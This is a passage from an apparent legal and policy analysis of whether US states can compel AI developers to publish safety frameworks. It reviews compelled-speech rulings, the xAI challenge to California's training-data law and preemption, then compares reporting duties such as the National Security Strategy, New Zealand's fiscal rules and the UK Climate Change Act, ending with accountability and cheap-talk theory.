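Safety frameworks contain predictions about harm as well as rules. The Ninth Circuit considered compelled predictions of this kind in NetChoice v. Bonta, decided a few weeks before the X case. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to assess whether their services could harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce those risks. Businesses had to give the assessments to the attorney general on request, but the public would not see them. The court still found the requirement likely unconstitutional because it made companies give opinions on a contested subject and enlisted them in limiting what children could read.

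A company could therefore win a compelled-speech case even if its report is confidential. SB 53's risk summaries are confidential but still compelled speech, and the better defence of them is that they cover different risks from the reports required by the children's law. That law asked companies to judge the harmfulness of lawful speech, whereas SB 53 asks about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and excludes information that a user could find elsewhere in a similar form. The dispute over the rest of the children's law has continued, and Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Precedent Shades California's Internet Safety Injunction* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit heard a further appeal in January 2026.

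The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. has taken a narrower view of Zauderer. A 2010 statute made companies investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of Congo. If a company could not rule this out, it had to state in a report and on its website that the products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC (2015), the court voted two to one to strike down the compelled statement but left most of the duty to investigate and report in place. The majority held that Zauderer applies only to advertising and product labels, and thought the phrase made companies confess to moral responsibility for a war. It also found the benefits of the disclosure speculative.

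A federal publication duty could be more vulnerable to challenge in that court than a state duty elsewhere, because a safety framework is neither an advertisement nor a label. The decision also gives legislators a practical reason to collect evidence that publication does some good. For drafting, it implies that a legislature can ask a developer to report that nobody outside the company tested safeguard Y, but should avoid making the developer call its model "not proven safe".

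Climate disclosure is the closest parallel to safety frameworks, and an awkward one for SB 53's defenders. California's SB 261 requires large companies to publish a report on their climate-related risks and how they are mitigating them (Jones Day, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Its companion, SB 253, requires companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. At a hearing in January 2026, the judges tried to distinguish standardised factual data from narrative that depends on judgement (FBT Gibbons, *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*, 2026).

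The courts seem to have drawn the line roughly there. Akin Gump's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261?* summarises an autumn 2026 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit allowed some of the emissions reports as commercial speech. The court continued to block all of SB 261 as likely unconstitutional, along with reports on Scope 3 emissions, which arise in a company's supply chain and from the use of its products. It has not finally decided the merits, but much of SB 53, like SB 261, requires companies to describe risks and mitigation in their own words.

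### Rulings in favour of disclosure

The best precedent for an AI publication duty is *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers report information about certain medicines, including how they arrived at a price. Two of the three judges treated these reports as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. Under their ruling, the state could require companies to report on an internal decision process, their pricing strategy. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on this point because he considered pricing strategy non-commercial speech.

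Part of the Appeal, in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, reads the decision as reserving strict scrutiny for reports that force a company to make a political or ideological statement. If that is right, most of a safety framework should not face strict scrutiny. This reading seems a little optimistic given the blocked climate reports, and the Supreme Court may yet replace it. The manufacturers' association, PhRMA (2026), has asked the Court to take the case. It argues that the Ninth Circuit would apply intermediate scrutiny to any reporting duty about a specific product and accept almost any gap in public information as a justification. Oregon's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) replies that the Ninth Circuit applied settled law to particular facts.

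On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on the Oregon case. *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) says the Court does this in about a dozen cases a term, and takes the request as a sign that the justices are considering the case. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which would welcome a reversal, but his reading is a common one. A ruling against Oregon would weaken the legal basis for all three state AI laws.

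New York has won a case that looks much like the one California lost. Its Stop Hiding Hate Act requires social media companies to report how they define and moderate hate speech, disinformation and similar content. X Corp. sued in 2025, and federal trial judge John Cronan dismissed the suit in August 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026) quotes him as finding that the law only requires companies "to speak truthfully about their offerings".

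Cronan's ruling is hard to reconcile with Smith's opinion. Smith thought a platform's definition of hate speech expressed a political view, whereas Cronan thought it described a product. Cronan sits in a different circuit, so Smith's ruling did not bind him, and his own ruling binds no other court. For now, a developer would probably rather challenge a disclosure duty in California than in New York.

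A ruling by New York's highest court also shows how a narrow reading can make a law easier to defend. *New York Court of Appeals Roundup* (Mann and Polster, 2026) describes the state's Hateful Conduct Law, which requires social networks to have a policy on hateful conduct and carries penalties of up to $1,000 a day. A federal judge blocked the law, and the federal appeals court asked New York's highest court what it required. The New York court answered in June 2026 that a network could comply without referring to the state's definition of hateful conduct and did not have to respond to users' reports (New York Appellate Digest, 2026). An AI developer would likewise have less reason to object to a publication law that let it describe its tests in its own terms than to one that made it use the state's.

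### The xAI case and federal preemption

Only one of these challenges, xAI's suit against California's AB 2013, concerns AI itself. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data, covering twelve topics. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). xAI also argued that the law compels speech.

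In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it proceeds. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that the company would prevail, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success.

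The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of the company's case and cited the recent rulings on drug prices and climate, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

Supporters of AB 2013 compare it to an ingredient label. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) overstates the record in saying that courts have consistently rejected arguments like xAI's, since X Corp. won its challenge to AB 587 and manufacturers won theirs to the conflict-minerals statement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues more cautiously that governments should have substantial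 leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

A win for California would help SB 53 but would not guarantee that courts uphold it. Which datasets a developer used is a matter of fact, while setting a threshold for catastrophic risk involves predicting harm and judging when to act.

The xAI case also shows why a duty with no penalty could be hard to challenge in court. A company can usually sue before the state acts only if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI met this requirement because California would not rule out acting against it. If a statute gave nobody the power to enforce publication, a developer might struggle to show such a threat. The developer could also ignore the statute, so legislators would gain little.

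Federal law could preempt (displace) state AI laws whether or not they violate the First Amendment. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

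An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. The task force would have to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, and so far there is little federal law on frontier AI for SB 53 to conflict with. The task force could argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, but that argument has been difficult to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from other states. Congress is the more serious threat to the state laws because it can override them directly.

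### Three versions of an AI duty

Suppose a state requires developers only to post the release criteria they already use, such as the rule about X and Y. This resembles the duty to post terms of service, which survived the X Corp. litigation, and the state could argue that the rule is a fact about how the company handles a product it sells. The developer's best reply is that AB 587 also covered only existing policies, and Smith thought this did not make the reports commercial. An internal rule for pausing training may also have little to do with any sale. The state would probably win, since the rule mentions no political controversy and the company would not have to defend it. But a company could avoid the duty by having no written criteria.

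The actual statutes go further. They list topics and require a developer to write a framework if it has none. A challenger would quote Smith's objection to making companies "recast" their practices "in language prescribed by the State" and point to the blocked climate reports. The challenger could add that researchers disagree sharply about whether models might escape human control, so a framework on that subject takes a side. California answers that its topics concern engineering and management. A developer can describe how it tests for loss of control while stating that it considers the danger remote, and it can set its own thresholds. Drug makers must likewise explain their pricing, whatever they think of the politics of drug prices.

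California seems to have the slightly better argument. Its position is strongest on disclosing tests, safeguards and outside evaluators, and weakest on requiring developers to give reasons. SB 53 requires a published justification for every material change to a framework, and Smith distinguished a company's reasons for its policies from the policies themselves. Answerability depends on giving reasons, so the most useful part of the duty may also be the easiest to challenge. If a court struck down the justification requirement, the rest could survive, because California courts normally keep the valid parts of a statute.

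A state might instead ask a developer to publish what probability of a mass-casualty accident it considers acceptable. There is a serious argument for this, because a company that releases a dangerous model has already accepted some risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it, and the figure is arguably the criterion that matters most. But answering requires a moral and political opinion, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. The developer could then point to several less intrusive laws, such as requirements to publish the test results, the conditions for release and the name of the person who approved it. Readers could infer from these how much risk the company had tolerated.

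Legislators can get much of the same information by asking about conduct. Asking which test result would stop a developer from releasing a model has a factual answer, even if it is "none", whereas asking how much risk society should accept calls for an opinion. A state could also avoid most of the compelled-speech problem by requiring an outside test before release, since this regulates what the developer does. The First Amendment can therefore make it easier to require a safeguard than to require a company to explain why it skipped one, though a developer might still argue that releasing a model is speech.

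### Trade secrets and security

Companies can also object that publication takes their property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate them. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to hand over their ingredient lists for possible publication.

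Oregon's drug law keeps designated trade secrets off the state's website unless officials decide that the public interest requires disclosure. All three judges in the Ninth Circuit case rejected the manufacturers' general challenge to that exception, and Judge Bea noted that Oregon's trade secret laws had long included a public interest exception. PhRMA reads the ruling as denying protection to any company in a highly regulated industry, and SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* lists this issue as one of the two questions before the Supreme Court. If that reading is right, an AI developer might have a stronger claim than a drug maker, because AI has been regulated only lightly and recently.

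SB 53 mostly avoids the trade-secret problem by letting developers redact what they publish. xAI had to show that the information AB 2013 covers qualifies as a trade secret, and Bernal found its claim too abstract. A developer would have an even harder time challenging a law that lets it withhold its trade secrets. Few decision criteria seem likely to qualify anyway, because a trade secret is valuable only if competitors don't know it, and most large developers have already published their frameworks. A competitor gains little from knowing that a company won't release a model above a certain threshold, although it might learn something from the details of the test.

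The security case for redaction is stronger, because a full description of a dangerous-capability test could show an attacker which requests the safeguards miss. The developer can withhold the test questions and still disclose that a threshold exists, what happens when a model crosses it, whether the tested model did, and who checked. If the developer redacts the threshold itself, outsiders cannot tell whether it followed its own rule.

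### The European Union

European companies also have rights to free expression, to conduct a business and to protect their secrets under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But EU law has no counterpart to the American presumption against laws that dictate the content of speech. A legislature may limit these rights if the limit has a basis in law, respects their core and is proportionate to a legitimate aim. A court would therefore ask whether a publication duty was suited to its aim and went no further than necessary. It would not first have to decide whether a safety framework is commercial speech.

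The AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, much as AB 2013 does. The EU could probably also require them to publish full safety frameworks, with redactions to protect secrets and security, so its weak publication duty is mainly a policy choice. An American legislature that wanted a stronger duty would have to draft it to withstand challenges in court.

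## The record of laws that require national strategies

Even if courts let a state make developers publish their criteria, the developers may not follow them. The AI statutes are too new to show how often that will happen, but governments have had similar duties for decades. Several countries have laws that require the government to publish its strategy or the rules it intends to follow, and some of these laws impose no penalty on a government that publishes late or doesn't follow what it published.

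### The US National Security Strategy

The main American example is the National Security Strategy, the president's report on the country's aims abroad and how to achieve them. Congress first required it in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, a law that mostly reorganised the Defense Department. According to the political scientist Don Snider, quoted in History News Network's *Did President Bush Have to Submit a National Security Strategy Report*, most members accepted that the government had a strategy but doubted that it was coherent or looked far enough ahead.

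Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the president to send Congress a strategy every year, on the day he submits his budget. The strategy must describe the country's vital interests and goals, the commitments and military capabilities it needs, and how the government proposes to use its political, economic and military power. It must also assess whether those capabilities are adequate. Since 1999, a new president has had to send an additional report within 150 days of taking office. The statute sets no penalty for a late report and does not require the president to act on the strategy.

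The law no longer requires the president to publish a national security strategy. Congress originally asked for a classified and an unclassified version, but since 2019 it has required only the classified one, to which the president may add an unclassified summary. (Congress tried to make the same change in 2016, but the amendment failed because it misquoted the statute.) Presidents have still published their strategies. The White House's *National Security Strategy* (2025) opens by saying that all Americans need to know what the country is trying to do and why. Publishing gives a president or an AI developer an audience, and neither needs much pressure to publish when the document contains only what they want to say.

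### Nineteen strategies in forty years

Presidents have sent Congress fewer than half of the national security strategies the law required. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2015 National Security Strategy* counts 16 between 1987 and January 2017, and the Service's *National Defense Strategy* (2025) discusses three more, from 2017, 2022 and 2025. That makes 19 in the forty years to 2026. In the same period, the law required 40 annual reports and, on a strict reading, five more from presidents who had just taken office.

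Compliance became much worse over time. From 1987 to 2000, a strategy appeared every year except 1989 and 1992. Since 2001, seven have appeared in 26 years. Rebecca Lissner, a lead author of the Biden administration's strategy, told Lindsay in *Are We Ready?* that by custom each president now produces one per term. Congress has tolerated this custom without writing it into the statute.

No president has met the 150-day deadline with a full strategy. George W. Bush published his first in September 2002, more than a year late. Barack Obama was about eleven months late, Donald Trump six months in 2017, and Joe Biden almost sixteen months, although Biden had issued a short interim document in time. The Trump administration released the latest strategy on 4 December 2025 (Pompilio 2025, *Trump Administration Releases 2025 National Security Strategy*), 168 days after the 19 June deadline. CSIS's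 *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* mentions reports that arguments inside the administration over China, during trade talks, delayed the release. No strategy for 2026 seems to have followed, since the German Marshall Fund's *The US National Security Strategy Turns One* still treated the 2025 document as current on 2 December 2026.

Bill Clinton's first national security strategy reportedly went through 21 drafts and arrived a year and a half late. In 1994 Senator Strom Thurmond complained that the report was generally late and had "seldom met the expectations" of those who had helped pass the 1986 act. Dale (2013), in *National Security Strategy*, another Congressional Research Service study, reviewed the full set of strategies that Congress requires and judged the executive branch's compliance "mixed at best", in both content and form.

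The gaps in content are more instructive than the missed dates. Dale found that recent strategies described objectives and activities but generally did not address risk, meaning the gap between what the government expects to need and what it plans to be able to do, even though the statute requires an assessment of it. The strategies also rarely ranked their objectives or specified which agency was responsible for what, but the statute requires neither. In *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats*, Tucker (2026) similarly describes the Pentagon's autumn 2026 update on its own defence strategy as listing accomplishments while masking depleted weapons stocks. Officials will describe their goals at length, but getting them to admit that they may not reach those goals is much harder, and a statute that requires only a description probably won't achieve it.

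Congress deserves some of the blame. Requiring a new grand strategy every year makes little sense, and events overtook several of the reports in the 1990s before anybody could use them. The strategy also competes for attention with many other reports. *A Report on Reports*, by two Pentagon officials, Kenney and Smith, counts 1,145 reports that Congress assigned to their department in a single legislative cycle, and about 4,000 active ones in all. Staff needed three months to find the new ones in the text of the laws. Kenney and Smith want a lighter load, so they are not neutral, but their complaint that congressional committees keep no index of the reports they order matters, because a legislature without one will often fail to notice that a report is missing.

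### Why courts seldom help

A citizen who sued for an overdue strategy would probably fail. The most relevant case concerns a much less ambitious report. In 1986 Congress approved a compact that let citizens of Micronesia and the Marshall Islands live and work in the United States, and it required an annual report on how this affected Hawaii and the US territories. The government filed one in 1989 and then nothing for seven years. Guam, Hawaii and the Northern Mariana Islands sued in November 1995, and the government filed another report the following September. The trial judge found it inadequate and ordered the government to produce fuller reports that disclosed their data and methods.

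The Ninth Circuit reversed that order in *Guerrero v. Clinton* (Rymer 1998), reasoning that "no legal consequences flow from the report". Congress had no obligation to consider the report, let alone to spend money because of it, so a better report could not cure the harm the islands complained of. The court relied on a 1988 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, which had feared a large number of failure-to-report cases and had seen no workable standard for judging whether a report was detailed enough. Congress could itself respond to a report it thought was poor.

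The ruling bars judges only from reviewing the quality of such a report. The government had conceded that it had to file something, and by then it was filing. A plaintiff who sued over a missing report might have a better chance, and the dates suggest that the lawsuit itself may have prompted the 1996 report. But a suit over the National Security Strategy would face another obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency whose actions courts can review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

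Rymer also explained what would have changed the result. In an earlier case about whaling, sanctions followed automatically once the commerce secretary certified that a country was endangering a fishery conservation programme, so his choice whether to certify had legal consequences and courts could review it. Legislators can copy this by barring a developer from releasing a model until it has published a framework that meets certain conditions. The framework would then have a legal consequence, and most of the reasoning in Guerrero would no longer apply.

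### What Congress can do instead

Dale notes that committees can hold hearings on the thinking behind a strategy, and that individual members can make public statements or write to the White House. These actions have few consequences for a president.

Withholding funds is a stronger way to enforce a reporting requirement, but Congress seldom does it. Webert, Reynolds and Anderson (2018), in *Tracking Down the NDAA Reports*, checked 13 reports that had fallen due under the latest annual defence act and found that the administration had submitted four. They thought Congress would rarely succeed in withholding funds, since the president could veto the attempt.

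A recent exception is not very encouraging. The defence act passed in December 2025 withheld a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget. To get it released, he had to hand over unedited video of military strikes on suspected drug boats and, as PBS reported, the order behind them. The same provision covered overdue quarterly reports (Deseret News, 2025). Six months later, a Senate bill repeated the demand for the videos and raised the share to 75 per cent (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The new proposal suggests that the first cut had not worked.

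Congress can also rewrite the duty. In 2011 it ordered the president to submit an implementation plan for part of the 2010 strategy, with a timeline and an account of the obstacles so far. In 2016 it replaced the Pentagon's four-yearly review with a new National Defense Strategy and set up an outside commission to examine the assumptions behind that document. The commission was an improvement because it gave Congress a second opinion from people who had not written the strategy. But these changes applied to the Defense Department, and apart from the rules on classification, Congress left the president's own duty as it was.

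### Whether the strategy disciplines planning

Defenders of the duty can still argue that it is useful inside the government, where outsiders don't see its effects. Lissner recalled being advised, when drafting, to write for a mid-level State Department official who wants to carry out the president's orders but doesn't know what they are. Such officials borrow the strategy's language for their memos and their bosses' speeches. Webert and his co-authors add that some reports force a decision, because agencies that have to state a position must first agree on one. The arguments over China that reportedly delayed the 2025 strategy fit this account, though the officials may have hidden their differences instead of settling them.

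Other close observers are unconvinced. CNAS's *The 2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) says that strategies more often supply a "post hoc rationale" for whatever a president was inclined to do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking a Trump Twist of the National Security Strategy* suggests that the White House saw the latest one as mostly a "box-checking exercise". Critics could also point to the following year, when the administration removed Venezuela's leader and fought a costly war with Iran despite the strategy's professed preference for non-interference.

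The German Marshall Fund replies that departing from a strategy is not failure, since every recent strategy has faced unforeseen events. That defence is fair in general but less persuasive for Iran and Greenland, which the Fund itself calls choices rather than surprises. Nobody can say for certain that the war with Iran violated the strategy, because its preference for non-interference sets no threshold for when intervention is justified. A developer's promise to pause "where appropriate" also lacks a threshold.

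The strategy probably guides officials who want to know what the president thinks and have no better way to find out, but there is little sign that it restrains the president. If the same holds inside an AI company, a published framework would shape the work of the staff who build the tests and write the launch documents, but it would have the least effect when the chief executive badly wants to launch.

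### Published rules for the use of force

Section 1264 of the American defence authorisation act for 2018 comes much closer to a duty to publish decision criteria. In December 2016 the Obama administration voluntarily published its legal and policy rules for using military force. Human Rights First's *Letter to President Trump on NDAA Reporting Requirement* recounts how Congress turned this into a duty a year later.

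Section 1264, now also in the U.S. Code, requires a report by 1 March each year. In it, the president must give the criteria for deciding whom the military may lawfully target under the authorisation that Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, list every change to the wider rules on the use of force, and provide "legal, factual, and policy justifications" for each change. The president must also notify the relevant committees within 30 days of a change. Only the annual report needs a public part, which must include each change and the reasons for it.

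Section 1264 closely resembles California's SB 53, including the 30-day deadline. But SB 53 sets no standard for a developer's justification, whereas Section 1264 requires a president to address the law, the facts and the policy, which makes a one-line answer harder to defend.

Presidents have at least used the procedure. Trump sent the first report on 12 March 2018, the last permitted day (Trump, 2018, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on Legal and Policy Frameworks*). Congress then made the report annual, and Trump sent the next one on 16 October 2020, seven and a half months late (Trump, 2020). Biden issued interim guidance on the use of force on his first day in office, and the White House notified Congress of it (White House, 2021). The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), sent on time in February 2026, disclosed that Trump had rescinded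 Biden's 2022 policy and restored the rules from his own first term. These are significant changes to rules about killing people, which governments have often kept secret.

The public still learns less than the statute's text suggests. The public report of Trump's decision to restore his old rules on 30 January 2025 came about thirteen months later. A change made in early January could stay out of the public reports for almost fourteen months. The reports also cover only changes. In 2018 the White House explained that any item missing from both the report and its classified annex remained as it was in 2016. Readers without access to the annex can't tell whether an item is missing from the report because nothing changed or because the change is secret. And a report can name a set of rules without reproducing it. The public first saw Trump's rules, partly redacted, in 2021, after the New York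 Times and the American Civil Liberties Union sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

The boat strikes exposed a more basic weakness, which is that the military can act on a criterion before Congress receives it. The strikes began in September 2025. About a month later, the Pentagon told Congress that Trump had "determined" that drug cartels were armed groups and that their shipments amounted to an armed attack on the United States. The Intercept (2025) called this a fundamental change in official policy, and Senator Jack Reed said that the administration had offered no credible legal justification. By June 2026 the strikes had killed more than 200 people. The Pentagon may have sent its notice to meet a legal requirement other than section 1264, but a 30-day period for notices permits this order of events either way.

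### Explained departures in New Zealand

New Zealand's Fiscal Responsibility Act 1994 openly provided for the likelihood that a government would break its own rules. The act set out principles for the public finances, such as keeping debt at a prudent level and, once debt reached that level, balancing the budget on average over time. It did not define "prudent" but required each government to publish its own interpretation and then report against it.

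A government could depart from the principles only temporarily, and the finance minister had to state the reasons, how the government intended to return to the principles, and how long it expected this to take. The act set no penalty for a bad reason or a missed date. As a check on the figures, it required the Treasury to publish its own economic and fiscal forecasts, signed by its chief official, including a set shortly before each election. In 2004 Parliament moved these rules into the Public Finance Act, where they remain in amended form.

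Supporters of the act point to the fall in the government's net debt, from about half of national income in the early 1990s to well under a tenth by 2008. The act explains only part of this fall, since the budget had already returned to surplus the year before it took effect, and both main parties wanted lower debt. Since the pandemic, successive governments have repeatedly pushed back the year in which they expect a surplus, so a "temporary" departure can last a long time. But each postponement is public, and the opposition can compare the new date with the old one, whereas a president who neglects the National Security Strategy leaves no record as definite as this.

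### Climate plans in British courts

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 sets an emissions target for 2050, which Parliament tightened to net zero in 2019. It also requires the government to set a legal cap on emissions, known as a carbon budget, for each five-year period. The responsible minister must prepare policies that the minister considers will enable the country to meet these budgets, and report them to Parliament. An independent Climate Change Committee publishes a progress report every year, and the government has to reply.

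The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 imposes no fines. Courts enforce it through judicial review, the general procedure by which British judges decide whether a public body has acted lawfully. In 2022 Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project challenged the government's Net Zero Strategy. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95 per cent of the cuts needed for the carbon budget of 2033 to 2037. The published strategy did not mention the shortfall, and the minister had approved it without knowing how much each policy would contribute. The High Court ruled that the government had breached the act and ordered a new report.

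The three groups also challenged the replacement plan and won again in May 2024. This time the court found that the minister had assumed every policy would deliver its full emissions savings, without enough information about the risk that some would not. A new government published another plan in October 2025.

The two judges examined whether the minister had enough information to reach the conclusion the act required, and whether Parliament had been given what it needed to scrutinise the plan. Neither ordered a cut in emissions or chose a policy. American judges in the cases behind Guerrero had seen no usable standard for this kind of review. The British judges had one because the act sets a cap in tonnes, against which a plan can be checked. Each round of litigation took a year or more and produced only another document, but two governments had to redo their work. No court has made a president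 redo a National Security Strategy.

### An AI duty on each model

In the running example, the developer broke its own rule by releasing a model without testing safeguard Y. Each of the four statutes suggests a different duty for that developer.

| Model | What the developer would publish | What follows if it releases the model with Y untested |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Strategy | A yearly statement of its aims and methods on catastrophic risk | Nothing; the next statement need not mention it |
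| Section 1264 | Its release rule, and each change to the rule with factual and policy reasons | It must report the change of rule, perhaps long after the release |
| New Zealand | Its release rule and, for any departure, the reasons, the way back and a date | It may go ahead if it says when it will have tested Y |
| UK Climate Change Act | A plan for keeping risk below a limit set in law | An outside committee reports the gap, and a court can order a new plan |

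The National Security Strategy is the weakest template, but it shows why calendar deadlines fail. Presidents miss them because nothing they want depends on meeting them. A developer wants to launch, so it is likely to publish a document that is required before launch. SB 53 already ties its transparency report to deployment. But the yearly review of the framework could fall behind schedule, as the yearly strategy did, if the attorney general took no interest in it.

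A duty modelled on section 1264 should require the developer to publish a new rule and its reasons some days before relying on it, instead of afterwards. This would close the 30-day gap in SB 53. The developer should also have to publish the complete current rule each time, so that outsiders don't have to piece it together from an old document and a series of amendments.

New Zealand's approach seems the most promising for a law without penalties, because it requires the developer to make a new commitment when it breaks its own rule. Comply-or-explain codes for listed companies also require reasons, but they do not always require a date for returning to compliance. METR's proposed exception for dangerous competition required a more painful admission, but it did not specify when the exception would end.

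A law that lets developers depart from a rule if they promise to return to it suits decisions they can reverse. A company that runs the model on its own servers can limit access, promise to test Y within sixty days and withdraw the model if the test fails. But once a company releases the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it cannot take them back, so a promise to return to the rule means little. A budget deficit does most of its damage slowly, whereas somebody could misuse a released model on the first day. For such releases, a legislature would need a condition that developers have no right to depart from.

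The British model offers the strongest check and suggests what a court could examine. The minister's mistake in 2024 closely resembles a safety argument that assumes every safeguard will work as designed. A court could ask whether the executive who approved a release had evidence on how likely the safeguards were to fail, without deciding how dangerous the model was.

Catastrophic risk has no agreed unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide, and a legislature that made developers estimate it against a legal limit would invite the compelled-speech objections that companies have already raised elsewhere. Judicial review applies to public bodies, so a statute would have to create the right to sue a private company, which California, New York and Illinois have declined to give to anyone but their attorneys general. A duty to publish that came with this right would no longer be publication without enforcement.

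All four models also depend on a legislature that has power over whoever writes the document. Congress sets the Pentagon's budget. In Britain and New Zealand, a government that loses the confidence of Parliament normally falls. A legislature can summon an AI executive to a hearing, but it does not set the company's budget and cannot dismiss its officers. The board and the investors have the closest equivalent powers, but they profit from an early launch. A government that buys AI services has some leverage because it could refuse to buy from a developer that departs from its own rule without explanation, though it might not want to give up the best model.

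The judges in Guerrero held back partly because they did not want to interfere between Congress and the executive branch. That reason does not apply when the defendant is a private developer, so a court could enforce a framework if the statute provided for it. The record of the National Security Strategy is therefore a poor guide to duties backed by penalties, such as those in SB 53. It is discouraging for duties without penalties, since presidents missed their deadlines for decades even though Congress controlled their budgets.

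## Theories of how unenforced statements can constrain

Presidents often ignored a reporting duty that carried no penalty, yet people and companies keep some promises that no court would enforce. Political scientists and economists have described several ways a public statement can restrain whoever makes it. All of them depend on someone reacting when the speaker breaks the promise, so they also help predict when publication will fail.

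### Whether answerability is enough

Suppose the developer in the running example releases its model above threshold X with safeguard Y untested and publicly explains its reasons, and nothing further happens. Scholars disagree about whether anyone has held the developer to account.

Andreas Schedler, the political scientist who divided accountability into answerability and enforcement in 1999, thought that information, justification and punishment usually go together, but that an act can still count as accountability without one or even two of them. Robert Behn, a scholar of public management, disagreed. Ackerman (2004), in *Accountability & Society*, quotes his view that "Accountability means punishment" and also includes rewards and punishments in the definition. Ackerman adds that an observer learns little from bare figures. For example, an official may report building 300 miles of highway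 when the budget called for 1,000. A published criterion at least gives observers a standard for comparison, like the budget's 1,000 miles.

Bovens takes a middle position in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). To be accountable, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor "may face consequences". Bovens argues that without possible consequences, the actor is only volunteering information. But the consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum can impose them. For example, an ombudsman who exposes a failure often leaves parliament to act on it.

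A developer that faces no legal penalty could therefore be accountable in Bovens's sense, provided it has to explain itself to a specific party and stands to lose something. Posting a framework on a website does not meet this test. In *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability*, an earlier and longer version of the argument, Bovens (2006) notes that an agency's public report leads to debate only if a journalist, an interest group or "a lonely Internet activist" notices it and prompts a body such as a parliamentary committee to take it up. A safety framework without enforcement is much like a citizen charter, in which a public service publishes the standards it intends to meet. Bovens excludes such charters because they involve no forum.

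Jonathan Fox's *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007) argues that transparency relies on shame, so it may not work on the shameless. Fox calls transparency "opaque" if the information does not reveal how an institution behaves, and "clear" if it reliably shows what the institution did and who was responsible. Accountability is "soft" if the institution only has to answer for its conduct, and "hard" if it can also face sanctions. Clear transparency can lead to soft accountability, but neither guarantees hard accountability. By this standard, even the precise rule about X and Y is partly opaque on its own, because it states only what the developer intends to do.

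The scholars also disagree about when accountability happens. Bovens places it after the fact, as does *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, though the paper allows that decision-makers may anticipate it. Ackerman thinks it can come first, citing American agencies, which must justify a new regulation before it takes effect. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them, so only an explanation given before the release could change the outcome.

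This disagreement is partly about terminology. Lindberg counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of "accountability" in the literature. But the choice of definition matters in practice because a legislature that followed Schedler could call developers accountable as soon as they had published their reasons. Bovens's definition is more useful for judging a publication duty because it directs attention to who will question the developer and what the developer could lose.

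### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ somewhat, the sender will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth falls into.

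For example, suppose a developer privately knows how readily it would delay a dangerous launch, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), and outsiders consider every value equally likely. Outsiders want to give the developer as much trust as it deserves, but the developer wants 0.1 more than that. It cannot credibly announce an exact figure, because outsiders know that a developer at 0.5 would claim 0.6, and if they discounted the claim, it would claim still more.

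Developers can still credibly make two broad claims, roughly "we are fairly committed" for those above 0.3 and something more modest for those below. Outsiders then give each group its average level of trust, 0.65 for the higher group and 0.15 for the lower. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching claims. Every other developer prefers the claim meant for its own group. If developers wanted 0.25 more trust than they deserved, their statements would convey nothing.

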